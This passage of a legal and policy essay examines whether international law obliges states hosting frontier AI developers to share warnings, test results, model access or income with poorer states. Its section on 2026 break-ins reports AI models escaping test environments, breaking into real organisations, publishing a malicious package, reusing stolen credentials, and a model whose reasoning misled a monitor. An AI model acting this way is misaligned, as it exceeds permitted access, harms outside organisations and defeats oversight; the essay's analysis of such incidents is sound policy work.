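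Okafor thinks the opponents are too few to matter. He writes that states with 99% of the world's population support the right and that states with about 10% do not. The two figures cannot both be correct. The supporters clearly represent most of humanity, but population does not determine whether a rule becomes custom. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that a series of General Assembly resolutions, passed against substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions, fell short of establishing opinio juris. The solidarity resolutions have the same weakness. Even if a custom did form, a state that had persistently objected during its formation could claim an exemption, and the EU told the Council in 2025 that its position was the same as in previous years.

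### Solidarity as a general principle

If the argument from custom fails, the ministry can try the general principles of law. Kamradt notes that the International Law Commission does not mention solidarity in its reports on them. But the Commission was explaining how to identify a general principle, not compiling a list, so the omission is weak evidence that solidarity isn't one. In the preamble to its 2016 draft articles on protecting people in disasters, the Commission did refer to the "fundamental value" of solidarity in international relations. However, it called solidarity a value rather than a principle there, and did not include it in the articles themselves.

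The ministry would still have to satisfy one of the Commission's two tests. The first requires a principle common to national legal systems. Many countries have social insurance and taxes that move money from rich to poor, and CIVICUS finds solidarity in constitutions across Latin America. A comparison covering every region might well find something common to them all. Applying it to relations between states would be harder. Within a country, a legislature decides how much each person contributes and an authority collects it. International law has no institution to do either, and without them the principle would lose most of what makes it work within a country.

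Under the second test, states as a community must have accepted the principle as an inherent part of international law. Okafor's argument fits this test rather well. He argues that a village whose members had no obligation to share vaccines with each other in a pandemic would hardly be a community, so if a global community exists, its members must owe one another some binding duties of solidarity. Okafor accepts that the case is much harder to make if there is no such community. But he accuses his opponents of inconsistency, because they treat the community as real enough to justify military intervention in weaker states under the "responsibility to protect" but not to justify sharing vaccines.

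The charge of inconsistency is sound against any government that holds both views, but it does not establish a rule, because such a government could become consistent by giving up the claim to intervene. The village example shows why a community should have duties to share, but Okafor admits that these might remain "merely at the moral or political level" without some consensus to turn them into law.

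He offers little evidence that states have already reached this consensus. He calls it a "well-accepted fact" that solidarity is an essential principle of international law, but he cites only MacDonald's 1996 article for the corresponding line in the draft's preamble. Scholarly writing cannot substitute for recognition by states, and Japan, Mexico and the EU have since told the Council that they do not recognise the principle.

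Eggett (2023) is more hopeful, arguing in *Solidarity as an International Legal Norm* that principles of solidarity already exist in international law and that particular rules may develop to strengthen them. But what a home state must do about the hospitals would still depend on those future rules.

### The OPAL pipeline

In *Germany v Poland* (C-848/19 P), a dispute about Russian gas, the Court of Justice of the European Union enforced a solidarity clause that nobody had defined. The ruling is evidence against the view that solidarity is too vague for law.

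The OPAL pipeline runs from Germany's Baltic coast, where the Nord Stream pipeline brought Russian gas ashore, south to the Czech border. EU law normally requires pipeline owners to give competing suppliers access. In 2009 Germany's regulator exempted OPAL, and the European Commission accepted the exemption on conditions that in practice limited the Russian company Gazprom to about half the capacity. In 2016 the Commission approved new terms that let Gazprom bid for much of the rest. Poland asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2016 decision because it feared that Gazprom would move gas away from the older routes through Poland and Ukraine and leave Polish supplies less secure.

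Poland relied on Article 194 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, under which the EU pursues the aims of its energy policy "in a spirit of solidarity between Member States". The treaty does not explain the phrase. The General Court annulled the decision in 2019. Germany appealed, arguing that energy solidarity was a political notion rather than a standard judges could apply, and that at most it obliged members to help each other in an emergency.

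The Court of Justice rejected both arguments in July 2021. It held that solidarity creates rights and obligations for the Union and its members, not only in a crisis but also in ordinary times. Before making an energy decision, they must consider the interests of other members that may be affected and weigh those interests where they conflict. The Commission's decision was annulled because it had not properly examined what the new terms would mean for Poland.

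The courts annulled a Commission decision about who could use an existing pipeline. Kamradt instead describes the breach as Germany's failure to consider Poland while building the pipeline. The difference affects how widely the case applies, because the judges were reviewing an official act by a common institution and did not order one state to give something to another.

Kamradt concludes from the case that a solidarity provision "need not be specific to obtain legal value", and he even sees its breadth as an advantage. This seems right, within limits. The judges found a workable duty in a five-word phrase without deciding how much solidarity members owe. But they had help that the health ministry would lack.

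The phrase was in an operative article that every member had ratified, so the judges had to decide only what solidarity meant, not whether it was law. By Kamradt's count, the word appears seventeen times in the two main EU treaties, which never define it. Unlike a state before the International Court of Justice, Poland could also sue without the other side's consent, because EU members accept the EU court's jurisdiction when they join.

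Membership also mattered, because the EU is a closed group with a shared energy market and connected gas networks, and the court could tell whose interests the Commission had to consider. A worldwide duty of this kind would be much harder to apply. Each EU member also expects to benefit from the clause eventually, which makes a loss easier to accept. A state with no frontier AI developer and a state with several have less reason to expect their positions to reverse.

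The EU can, without contradicting itself, enforce solidarity among its members and deny in Geneva that outsiders have a right to it, because its members agreed to solidarity with one another but never agreed to give outsiders that right.

### What such a duty would ask of a home state

Suppose the United States and other states signed an AI treaty with a clause like Article 194 and a court to apply it. The US government then plans an export control barring US companies from selling their newest model abroad. Under a duty like the one in OPAL, it would first have to find out which other parties use the model and what they would lose. If foreign hospitals depended on the model, officials would have to weigh that harm against the security risk and show that they had done so.

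The court accepted that EU energy policy may sometimes hurt a particular member state, and it did not hold that Poland's interests must prevail. In principle, the Commission could have studied Poland's position carefully and approved similar terms again. Likewise, a ministry might win its case over access to an AI model and then lose that access a month later, after a better-reasoned decision.

Such a duty would still be worth having, because a government that must examine the consequences abroad may choose a narrower restriction, exempt hospitals or allow time to switch to another model. Poland gained a practical result as well as a better explanation, since Gazprom lost the additional capacity.

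The duty would also apply to test results that the home state itself holds. If a government laboratory found that a model could help attackers shut down hospital networks, the government would have to consider the countries whose hospitals were exposed before deciding to keep the finding secret. Those countries would have a strong interest in learning of it. But the government would also have to consider parties who might prefer secrecy for fear that publication would help the attackers, so the duty would not always favour sharing.

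It would help least with the ministry's original problem. When a developer quotes its usual price and declines to share its tests, the developer's government has taken no decision that a court could annul. The ministry would have to argue that the government's failure to intervene was a breach. OPAL gives little support for that, because nothing in the judgment suggests that one member must make a private company supply another member on better terms.

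### Reading treaties and writing new ones

Without such a treaty, solidarity can still influence how lawyers interpret the promises states have made. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in light of the treaty's purpose and its context, which includes the preamble. If a treaty promised public hospitals "fair access" to AI models and its preamble mentioned solidarity, a home state could argue that one price for all customers is fair. The ministry could reply that among states in solidarity a fair price depends on what each can pay. The preamble would support the ministry's reading, perhaps decisively if the rest of the text didn't address the question.

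Solidarity could not help the ministry override clear treaty language. If a treaty provides for technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", as the EU demanded for medicines, an appeal to solidarity does not remove the need for the owner's agreement. The EU's negotiators presumably know this, which would explain why they argue over single adjectives even in non-binding texts.

A treaty that never mentions solidarity is harder to read in this way. Article 31 also requires interpreters to take account of other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. But they can consider solidarity on that basis only if it is already such a rule, which the ministry has been unable to prove. If the treaty's purpose is plainly to help weaker states, the ministry can argue from that purpose directly and hardly needs to invoke solidarity.

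In an AI treaty, where the word "solidarity" appears matters more than how it is defined. In the preamble it can help only a state that already has another promise to rely on, while in an operative article it can create a duty of its own if the drafters avoid "can" and "may" and do not make the duty subject to each party's national laws. If they also give a court the power to hear complaints, they can leave part of the meaning to the judges, as the EU's members did with gas. The judges will probably begin with a duty to consider and consult. Drafters who want a duty to hand over test results, or to supply a model at a price hospitals can pay, will have to write it into the treaty.

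## The duties to cooperate, prevent harm and assist weaker states

Until states write such a treaty, the health ministry has to rely on obligations they have already accepted. International law requires states to cooperate, to help other states fulfil economic and social rights, and to prevent serious harm across borders, and it sometimes requires more of states that can do more. The duty to prevent harm gives the ministry its best argument, though that argument is for access to information about dangerous models rather than to the models themselves.

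### Cooperation

In Article 56 of the UN Charter, all members pledge to act, jointly and separately, towards the aims in Article 55, which include higher standards of living and solutions to international health problems. The Charter is a treaty, so the pledge binds the United States and China, but it doesn't specify what each member has to do. A home state that pays for a few training courses abroad can say it has kept its pledge, and the ministry would struggle to prove otherwise.

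The International Court of Justice gave the duty to cooperate more substance in a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but they carry great weight because the Court uses them to state existing law. The Court found that customary law requires states to cooperate to protect the environment, whether or not they have joined a climate treaty, and that cooperation is "not a matter of choice". To explain the duty, it cited Article 1 of the Charter, on the UN's purposes, a 1970 General Assembly declaration and many environmental agreements, but not Articles 55 and 56 of the Charter.

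The duty to cooperate mostly concerns how states behave while they look for a solution. They must keep trying in good faith to agree on collective action, but they need not conclude a treaty. They may choose their own means, but they cannot present their efforts as voluntary and exempt from scrutiny. If the same duty applied to AI, a home state could not ignore the ministry's letter or stay away from all international talks, though it could still refuse an agreement after negotiating honestly.

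The ministry probably cannot establish a duty to make transfers from the Court's statement that the duty to cooperate requires "more than the transfer of finance or technology". A lawyer could argue that a duty requiring more than transfers must include transfers, but when the Court explained why developed states must provide climate finance, it relied on Article 9 of the Paris Agreement, under which they "shall provide financial resources". It took the duties on technology from Article 10. The Agreement does not fix an amount of finance, so the Court read the duty in light of the Agreement's temperature goal and concluded that developed states must provide enough to make the goal achievable, given what they can afford and what developing states need. States have no agreed goal of this kind for AI, so a court could not use the same method to work out what the hospitals should get.

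The Court also stressed that all states share the climate. States share the dangers of AI too, but a frontier model belongs to a company, so the analogy with climate works better for AI's dangers than for its benefits.

### More from those who can do more

Climate law also contains the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which bases each state's obligations on its capacity and its contribution to the problem. As a matter of fairness, the principle fits AI rather well, because the few countries whose developers create the risks also have most of the computing power and expertise.

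The Court held that the principle "does not establish new obligations" and only helps to interpret duties that exist for other reasons. It could mean that an existing duty requires the United States to supervise its developers more carefully than a country with one small laboratory must. But there is no existing duty to provide hospitals with a model, and the principle cannot create one.

The Court looked at each state's own circumstances and expected more of a state as its capacity grew, so the principle does not permanently divide states into those that owe assistance and those that receive it. China still describes itself as a developing country, but its government can do a great deal about AI, and on this reasoning its duties over AI would depend on that capacity.

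### The right to share in scientific progress

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) comes closest to promising access. Article 15 recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. Under Article 2(1), each party must take steps towards fulfilling the Covenant's rights, "individually and through international assistance and co-operation", to the maximum of its available resources. China ratified the Covenant in 2001. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so the ministry cannot rely on it against the state where most frontier developers are based.

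The United Nations committee that monitors the Covenant interpreted Article 15 in its General Comment 25 of 2020. Its comments do not bind states, but courts and governments often use them. Several passages would help the ministry, including one in which the committee says states must ensure access to applications of science that are critical to the right to health, and must make the best available ones accessible to everybody, especially the most vulnerable. It also says states have a duty to prevent unreasonably high costs for essential medicines, seeds and schoolbooks. An AI model that hospitals needed for diagnosis could plausibly be added to that list.

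But each state owes these duties chiefly to its own population, so the patients' first claim is against the ministry that is asking for help. Achermann and Besson note in *International cooperation under the human right to science* that the committee thinks Article 15 "reinforces" a general duty to cooperate internationally. The Covenant does not specify which foreign state must help, or how much. When states discussed a complaints procedure for the Covenant in 2005, Canada, France, the United Kingdom and others called international assistance an important moral obligation but denied that anyone had a legal entitlement to it.

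The phrase "available resources" is harder to apply to AI. A government can give away money from its budget, but a developer's model is not in the budget. For medicines, the committee expects governments, where necessary, to use compulsory licences, which let other manufacturers make a patented drug without the owner's consent. A patent describes the drug, but a developer keeps its model's weights secret, so permission to copy them would be of little use to anyone who did not already have them.

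The Covenant may be more useful against China as a limit on obstruction. One of the core obligations the committee lists is to foster scientific cooperation without restricting the movement of goods and knowledge more than Article 4 permits. If China banned exports of a model that foreign hospitals used, it would have to show that the ban had a basis in law and served only the general welfare. This obligation would not require China to make any company lower its price.

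The committee addresses risk more directly. It treats a right to information about the risks of particular scientific processes as part of the right to science. In controversial cases, it expects the public to learn of those risks so that a society can decide whether to accept them.

### The argument for a duty to warn

A state that asks for help has to explain why another state should provide it. A state that faces danger from its neighbour's territory has a simpler complaint, and lawyers have recognised it for much longer. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

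1. A state must take reasonable care to prevent activities in its territory from causing serious harm in other states.
2. Developing and testing frontier AI can cause such harm.
3. Reasonable care includes warning the states at risk and exchanging information with them.
4. A home state must therefore pass on what it knows about the risks of its developers' models.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further, arguing in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. A duty to inform is easier to defend, since a government can pass on a test result without first deciding how likely extinction is.

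### Does the duty reach beyond the environment?

In the climate opinion, the Court described the duty as one to prevent significant harm to the environment. The earliest case it cited was the Trail Smelter arbitration, about fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States. An AI model that breaks into a hospital's computers does not damage the environment in any ordinary sense.

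But the Court traced the duty to prevent harm to the Corfu Channel case, which did not concern pollution. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and warned nobody, though the Court did not find that Albania had laid them. It reasoned that no state may knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. This is a better precedent for the ministry than the climate opinion because Albania's breach was a failure to warn.

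However, Albania knew of a specific and deadly danger, while a home state may know nothing about a developer's unpublished tests. Governments also disagree about how the rule applies to computers. France and the Netherlands accept a duty of due diligence in cyberspace, but the United Kingdom said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established a specific duty. A court would probably find a duty to warn if a government knew that a model was about to shut down foreign hospitals, but it might not if the model had only copied a company's customer records.

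The more demanding parts of the climate opinion are harder to apply to AI. The Court called the standard of care "stringent" because science has established the risk to the climate beyond dispute, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that scientists have no such consensus about extinction from AI. Still, the Court treated precaution as part of due diligence, so a state breaches its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". As the law firm Gilbert + Tobin points out, the Court also found that states owe their climate duties to the international community as a whole, so a state can complain without having suffered special injury. If duties over AI were not owed to the whole community, the ministry would have to show that its own country was at risk.

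### Can AI cause the right kind of harm?

The most detailed account of prevention is the International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of nineteen articles with commentary. The articles cover harm to "persons, property or the environment", so their scope is wider than that of the climate opinion. The UN General Assembly's 2006 resolution *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* records that the Commission wanted states to turn the articles into a treaty, but states have not done so. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), written by the Commission's rapporteur on the subject, says that the Assembly "took note" of the articles. They bind states only where they reflect customary law, but the Court relied on the commentary in its climate opinion.

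Article 1 of the International Law Commission's articles on preventing transboundary harm limits them to activities that risk significant cross-border harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission added this phrase to exclude harm from monetary or social policies. The harm has to follow from the physical nature of the activity, without a policy decision in between. In the Commission's example, stockpiling weapons carries a risk of this kind because the weapons could explode by accident, but the risk of war does not count because somebody would have to decide to use them.

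Damage to someone's systems by a model that escapes a test resembles the explosion. A criminal's use of a model to attack a hospital is closer to the war, because a new human decision causes the harm. A home state might still have to consider how easily the model can be used for such attacks.

The word "physical" is hard to apply in either case. A stolen password is not a physical consequence. But if an intrusion disables a hospital's equipment, patients suffer physically, and human health comes first in the Commission's list of the interests that harm may affect. Judges could reasonably accept this as a physical consequence. However, the Commission's own examples were reservoirs, refineries and nuclear waste, so a home state would have reasonable grounds to object.

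The severity threshold is easier to meet, because "significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. The articles also cover a low probability of disastrous harm, so the ministry would not have to prove that a catastrophe was likely.

### What a careful state must tell others

Because due diligence requires only reasonable efforts, a model can cause harm abroad without its home state breaching this duty. The Commission asks for the care "expected of a good Government". Each state chooses its own mix of laws, licences and inspections. Where private companies run the activity, the state must regulate them but need not run it itself. The standard of care is higher for more dangerous activities and for states with more wealth and expertise.

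A state cannot use its own weak laws as an excuse. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, the United States complained that Britain had let shipyards build warships for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that Britain had overlooked its obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. The United States won that point, so it would find it hard to argue that it need not know about dangerous test results because American law gives it no power to obtain them.

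Article 12 requires the states concerned to exchange, "in a timely manner", all available information about the activity that is relevant to preventing harm. Article 17 requires a warning of emergencies "without delay", which the Commission explains as immediately upon learning of the emergency. The Court was more cautious in the climate opinion, holding that due diligence "sometimes" includes notifying and consulting other states, where an activity creates a risk of significant harm and states need to consult to decide how to prevent it. The premise that prevention includes warning therefore holds for clear and serious dangers, but not for every worrying laboratory result.

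The duty also covers only part of what developers know, because Article 12 concerns information about a particular activity. It would cover a finding that a certain model breaks into outside systems, but it would cover a general method for making models more honest only if other states needed that method to protect themselves from the model. The argument is therefore stronger for test results and incident reports than for safety research as a whole.

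The duty to exchange information begins only when a government becomes aware of something relevant. But the Commission expects states to make reasonable efforts to inform themselves and to keep looking for activities that carry a risk, and the Court requires them to "actively pursue" the scientific information they need. A home state that never asked its developers about dangerous failures would therefore find it hard to claim that it had taken care.

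If the ministry's government has reasonable grounds to suspect a risk, Article 11 allows it to act before it receives a warning. It can send the other state a documented explanation and ask it to reconsider whether it has a duty to notify. If the other state still sees no such duty, it must give its reasons in writing and consult if asked, but it does not have to stop the activity just because the ministry objects. For a danger that could reach almost any country through the internet, the Commission suggests exchanging information through international organisations. Some governments' AI safety institutes already share results with each other.

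### What a state may keep secret

Article 14 lets a state withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. According to the commentary, national law normally determines what counts as an industrial secret. For frontier AI, these exceptions could cover nearly everything of commercial value, including the weights, the training methods and the details of many tests. A government could also withhold information about an unpublished software flaw that a model had discovered, if it could show that secrecy was vital to its security.

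The state must still cooperate in good faith and provide "as much information as possible under the circumstances". For example, the Commission says it can still give a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the harm. On this reading, a home state could withhold a developer's test transcripts from the ministry, but not the fact that a model had proved able to break into hospital networks, or what an attack might do to them.

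The commentary describes Article 14 as a "narrow exception" to the duties in Articles 8, 12 and 13, on advance notification, exchange of information and informing the public. It does not mention Article 17, on emergencies. There is therefore a good argument that a state can never withhold notice of an emergency on grounds of secrecy, but the text of Article 14 has no such limit, as a home state would surely point out.

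### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models broke into three real organisations after being asked to retrieve hidden data from fictional networks. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment run by Irregular, a testing partner, had left them connected.

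One model attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to gain further access. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped once it identified the target as real.

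Under the 2001 articles, the state of origin would have to warn the states where the harm might occur. The Commission gives priority to the territory where an activity takes place, so if the test machines were in a third country, that country would have to give the warning, rather than the developer's home state. Anthropic's July report does not give the location of the machines or the victims. If everything happened in the United States, the incidents crossed no border and the articles would not apply. The same may be true of the OpenAI case, since Hugging Face is an American company.

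Suppose, however, that the American companies' test machines were in the United States and that some of the affected systems were abroad.

| Incident | Who would have to warn whom | When the duty would begin |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models break into three organisations, the earliest in April | The United States would warn the states where the victims are | When the US government learned of it; Anthropic identified the cases on 24 July and published them on 30 July |
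| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems in January | The same | Not before August, when Anthropic found the case |
| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions online during a British government test | The United Kingdom would warn the states where the affected systems are | When its AI Security Institute learned of it; the institute reported it on 4 August |

Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July, but its July report does not mention telling any government. If the US government learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic published them, the government's duty to warn began six days after the company had the facts. Requiring developers to report such incidents at once would have removed most of that delay, and a state without such a requirement might be failing to exercise due diligence. In the British case, the tester was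 part of the government, so there was no such delay. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had also deliberately given the model internet access, which makes the risk easier to foresee.

A prompt warning would have been useful, because the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. But a warning would not have stopped the malicious package, because the registry's own security systems removed it within about an hour, before any diplomatic message could have arrived.

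The damage may not have been "significant" in the Commission's sense. But the articles deal with risk, and a model that scans thousands of systems could just as easily have broken into a hospital. Before July, a home state might have argued that nobody could foresee this, but it can't argue that about the next test. The Court expects more care from states as knowledge improves.

The incidents also show why a single warning is not enough. In July, Anthropic thought the cases were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been biased towards continuing in their reasoning and reckless about possible harm. In a simulated version of one such test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the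 Mythos 5 break-in because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A foreign laboratory that read only the July report might have checked its internet connections without changing its monitors. Article 12 would require sharing the later findings as well as the first warning.

By voluntarily publishing all this, Anthropic gave foreign governments roughly what the articles would have required from the United States. A legal duty would matter more with a developer that preferred not to disclose such information. Even then, a country harmed for lack of a warning would have to prove that the warning would have helped. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, also finds that the rules on compensation for cross-border AI harm are still poorly developed.

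### Why the argument does not extend to access or income

The duty to warn covers harm that comes from the home state's territory. A hospital that cannot afford a frontier model is worse off than one that can, but the developer has not injured it, and nothing has crossed the border. Even if a home state cut off a model that the hospital already used, the loss would come from a policy decision, and the Commission wrote the "physical consequences" test to exclude such harm.

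The ministry could reply that access is sometimes a form of protection. If a new model can find weaknesses in hospital networks, the hospitals may need the same model to find them first. In some cases, limited access for defenders might be the best way to prevent the harm. But the home state may choose among reasonable means, and it could instead tell the hospitals which weaknesses to repair or require the developer to block attacks that use the model. The argument would at most support access for defence, and only while the danger lasted, which is much less than the ministry wants for its doctors.

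The duty to prevent harm can also weigh against sharing. A warning usually reduces the danger to the country that receives it, provided it does not include instructions for an attack. But sharing a model's weights lets the recipient, or anyone who steals them, run the model without the developer's safeguards. If the developer's home state handed over a dangerous model, it could breach the duty of prevention it owes to every other country.

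The argument gives even less support to a claim on developers' income. The Commission noted that states have schemes for transferring technology and money and called them a common interest, but did not make them part of the duty. In the climate opinion, the Court declined to apply the principle that the polluter pays, because the climate treaties do not contain it and states have not accepted that it applies directly between them without a treaty. If polluting does not by itself make a state owe anything, neither does having companies that earn money from a harmless model.

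## What can be shared, from safety research to model weights

The duty to warn covers only information about dangers, but states could agree to share much more. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides the possibilities into three groups: the resources used to make AI, access to finished models, and the money earned from AI. The resources include computing power, skilled people, training data and details of training methods. Access can mean an app, a connection that lets other software use the model over the internet (an API), or a copy of the weights.

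This classification has no separate category for safety research or for the tools that testers use. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, covers both, though only for exchanges between AI safety institutes (AISIs), the government bodies that test advanced models. The table combines the two accounts. Some entries, especially on withdrawal, are inferences from them.

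| Good | Main cost to the giver | Can the giver withdraw it? | What the recipient needs | Danger it can spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research and test results | Little money, but possible loss of trade secrets | No | Staff who can judge the findings and act on them | Can point attackers to a model's dangerous abilities |
| Evaluation tools | Little, once they exist | Only future updates | Engineers, computing power and a model to test | Some methods of drawing out dangerous abilities also help attackers |
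| Use of a model over the internet | Computing power for every request | Yes, at any time | Electricity, a connection, devices and usually money | Misuse, which the developer can monitor and block |
| Weights | Control over the model, often the developer's main asset | No | Chips, electricity and engineers | Misuse without the developer's safeguards |
| Computing power | High, because advanced chips are scarce | Yes for cloud services, hardly for chips already delivered | Engineers and data, plus a data center for physical chips | Can train or run dangerous models |
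| Training of experts | Moderate, over several years | Only future courses | Jobs that keep the experts in the country | Small, though skills can serve any purpose |
| Income | The whole sum | Only future payments | Institutions that can spend it honestly | Little that is specific to AI |

The ministry's two requests, for test results and for affordable use of a model, would place very different burdens on the developer. Sending test results to a hundred governments takes little more effort than sending them to one, so the developer's main worry is what competitors and attackers might learn. Each question a doctor asks the model uses computing power, and competitors can train imitations on the model's answers. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), developers may restrict access to prevent such imitation, which could also block socially valuable uses.

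In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues consider lower prices for poorer countries, which Netflix and Microsoft already offer, but doubt that AI developers would cut prices much, because some were losing money and customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the discount. Disguised locations should be a manageable problem for the ministry, since a developer can contract with one government and check which hospitals use the model.

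Money is the most flexible good, because the ministry could spend it on AI, nurses or generators. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, developers would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Governments could instead tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, but only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

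### Why access may be worth little

If the developer gave every hospital in the country a free account, a hospital in the capital might use it the same day, while a rural clinic with four hours of electricity a day would gain almost nothing. Dennis and colleagues report that 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and cite a study that found that 47% of the region's urban residents had internet access, but only 12% of its rural residents did.

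Weights would not solve the clinic's problem, and using them would require more of the ministry, which would need chips to run the model, engineers to adapt it and somebody to secure it. Dennis and colleagues call this resource interdependence, meaning that one resource may have little value without the others. Training courses could supply the engineers, but those engineers may leave the country. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022.

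Test results have the same problem. A report that a model can break into a certain type of hospital network is useful only if someone in the country understands the report, knows which hospitals have that type of network and can repair it. The World Internet Conference found most of the countries it studied relatively well prepared in institutions but weaker in technical safety and evaluation, and an institute with little technical capacity would not help the hospitals much.

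A legal duty to provide "access" could therefore leave the hospitals no better off even if the home state met it in full. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and AI applications for particular development goals, because both are useful and carry little risk. This is sensible, but it makes sharing AI look much more like ordinary development aid. Recipients may be unable to pay for whatever is not shared. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, points out that high public debt leaves many governments little room for costly AI programmes, and sees more promise in better governance and conditions that help businesses adopt AI.

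### What the safety institutes exchange

Some governments already share methods for testing AI. In November 2024 they set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Neither China nor any Latin American state is a member.

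The network has published three joint tests. The first, in November 2024, tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on topics including general academic knowledge and false statements by the model, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. Members documented their methods and discussed how differences in method affected the results. They also ran the model on two testing platforms to help them discuss how such platforms could work together. The second test examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

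The third and largest test, in July 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two parts, including one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. In English, agents behaved safely in roughly 40% of cases. The better of the two models reached about 57% in its best language, while the highest rate in an earlier test of ordinary conversation was about 99%. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model that is safe in conversation may still be unsafe when it acts. Members also tried using AI models as judges, which disagreed with human reviewers in 23% to 28% of cases.

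The UK led the other part, on cyberattacks. The British, Australian and EU testers ran two open models on the same tasks and varied the settings. Faults in the test environment occurred on 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so some scores may have understated the models' abilities. A ministry that relied on such scores without knowing about the faults could underestimate the danger to its hospitals.

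As well as receiving help, Kenya contributed new tasks and tools to the fraud tests, translated material and judged the results in its own language, and helped analyse the cyber tests. This comes close to MacDonald's idea of solidarity, in which every side has duties, because a member with no frontier developer supplied knowledge that richer members lacked. Kenya could do this because it had people assigned to the work.

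The network's output is much narrower than what the ministry wants. The report on the third test does not name the models and concentrates on methods, so a hospital could not use it to decide which product to avoid. The published participants in the second and third tests do not include the United States, where most of the relevant developers are, although it hosted the network's December 2025 meeting. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American institute, said in February 2026 that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

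The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide explains how to choose tests, make results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities. The French institute separately advised evaluators with few resources to identify the decision a test should inform, then begin with a light version of the test. A ministry could follow this advice without joining the network, for instance by checking a model's answers in the local language before buying it.

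### What the British and American institutes should withhold

Thurnherr's March 2025 proposal addresses the more sensitive information. She proposes that the institutes share information by default unless it is proprietary or could advance AI capabilities or increase security risks if it leaked.

- The institutes should freely share standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of AI incidents, and lessons about running an institute.
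- They should decide case by case on early safety research, detailed testing methods, forecasts and risk estimates. The same goes for test results that they share after a model's release.
- By default they should withhold weights, other trade secrets, access to unreleased models and test results before release. They should also withhold detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier companies, though they might share some of this with trusted allies.

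Safety research is hard to separate from other AI research. A method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable, and a test for dangerous abilities may have to show how to bring them out. The Canadian institute makes a similar compromise in its advice to evaluators. It favours openness about a test's purpose and method, but not about dangerous biological data or ways around safeguards.

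Thurnherr asks what serves British and American interests, so her categories don't show what those states owe others. One of her main reasons for secrecy is that companies might stop cooperating if an institute passed on too much. She acknowledges that this concern could weaken if governments gained the power to compel disclosure. A home state that wanted to share more could therefore start by giving itself that power in law.

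Her rule on timing is also poorly suited to incidents like the break-ins of 2026, some of which involved models still in testing. An institute that kept every result secret until release could fail to warn foreign hospitals in time. It could instead follow the approach of the transboundary harm articles and describe the danger in general terms without sharing the detailed results.

### Who should receive what, and why

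*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) briefly argues from fairness that everyone should share the benefits of AI because everyone bears some risk from its development. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a joint international AI project, adds that states uninvolved in AI development are likely to suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous systems. This reasoning favours the people who are most exposed and least protected, whether or not they can offer anything in return. It gives them a strong claim to warnings and protection, but a weaker one to free model access, because someone who bears a risk might reasonably ask the developer to reduce it instead.

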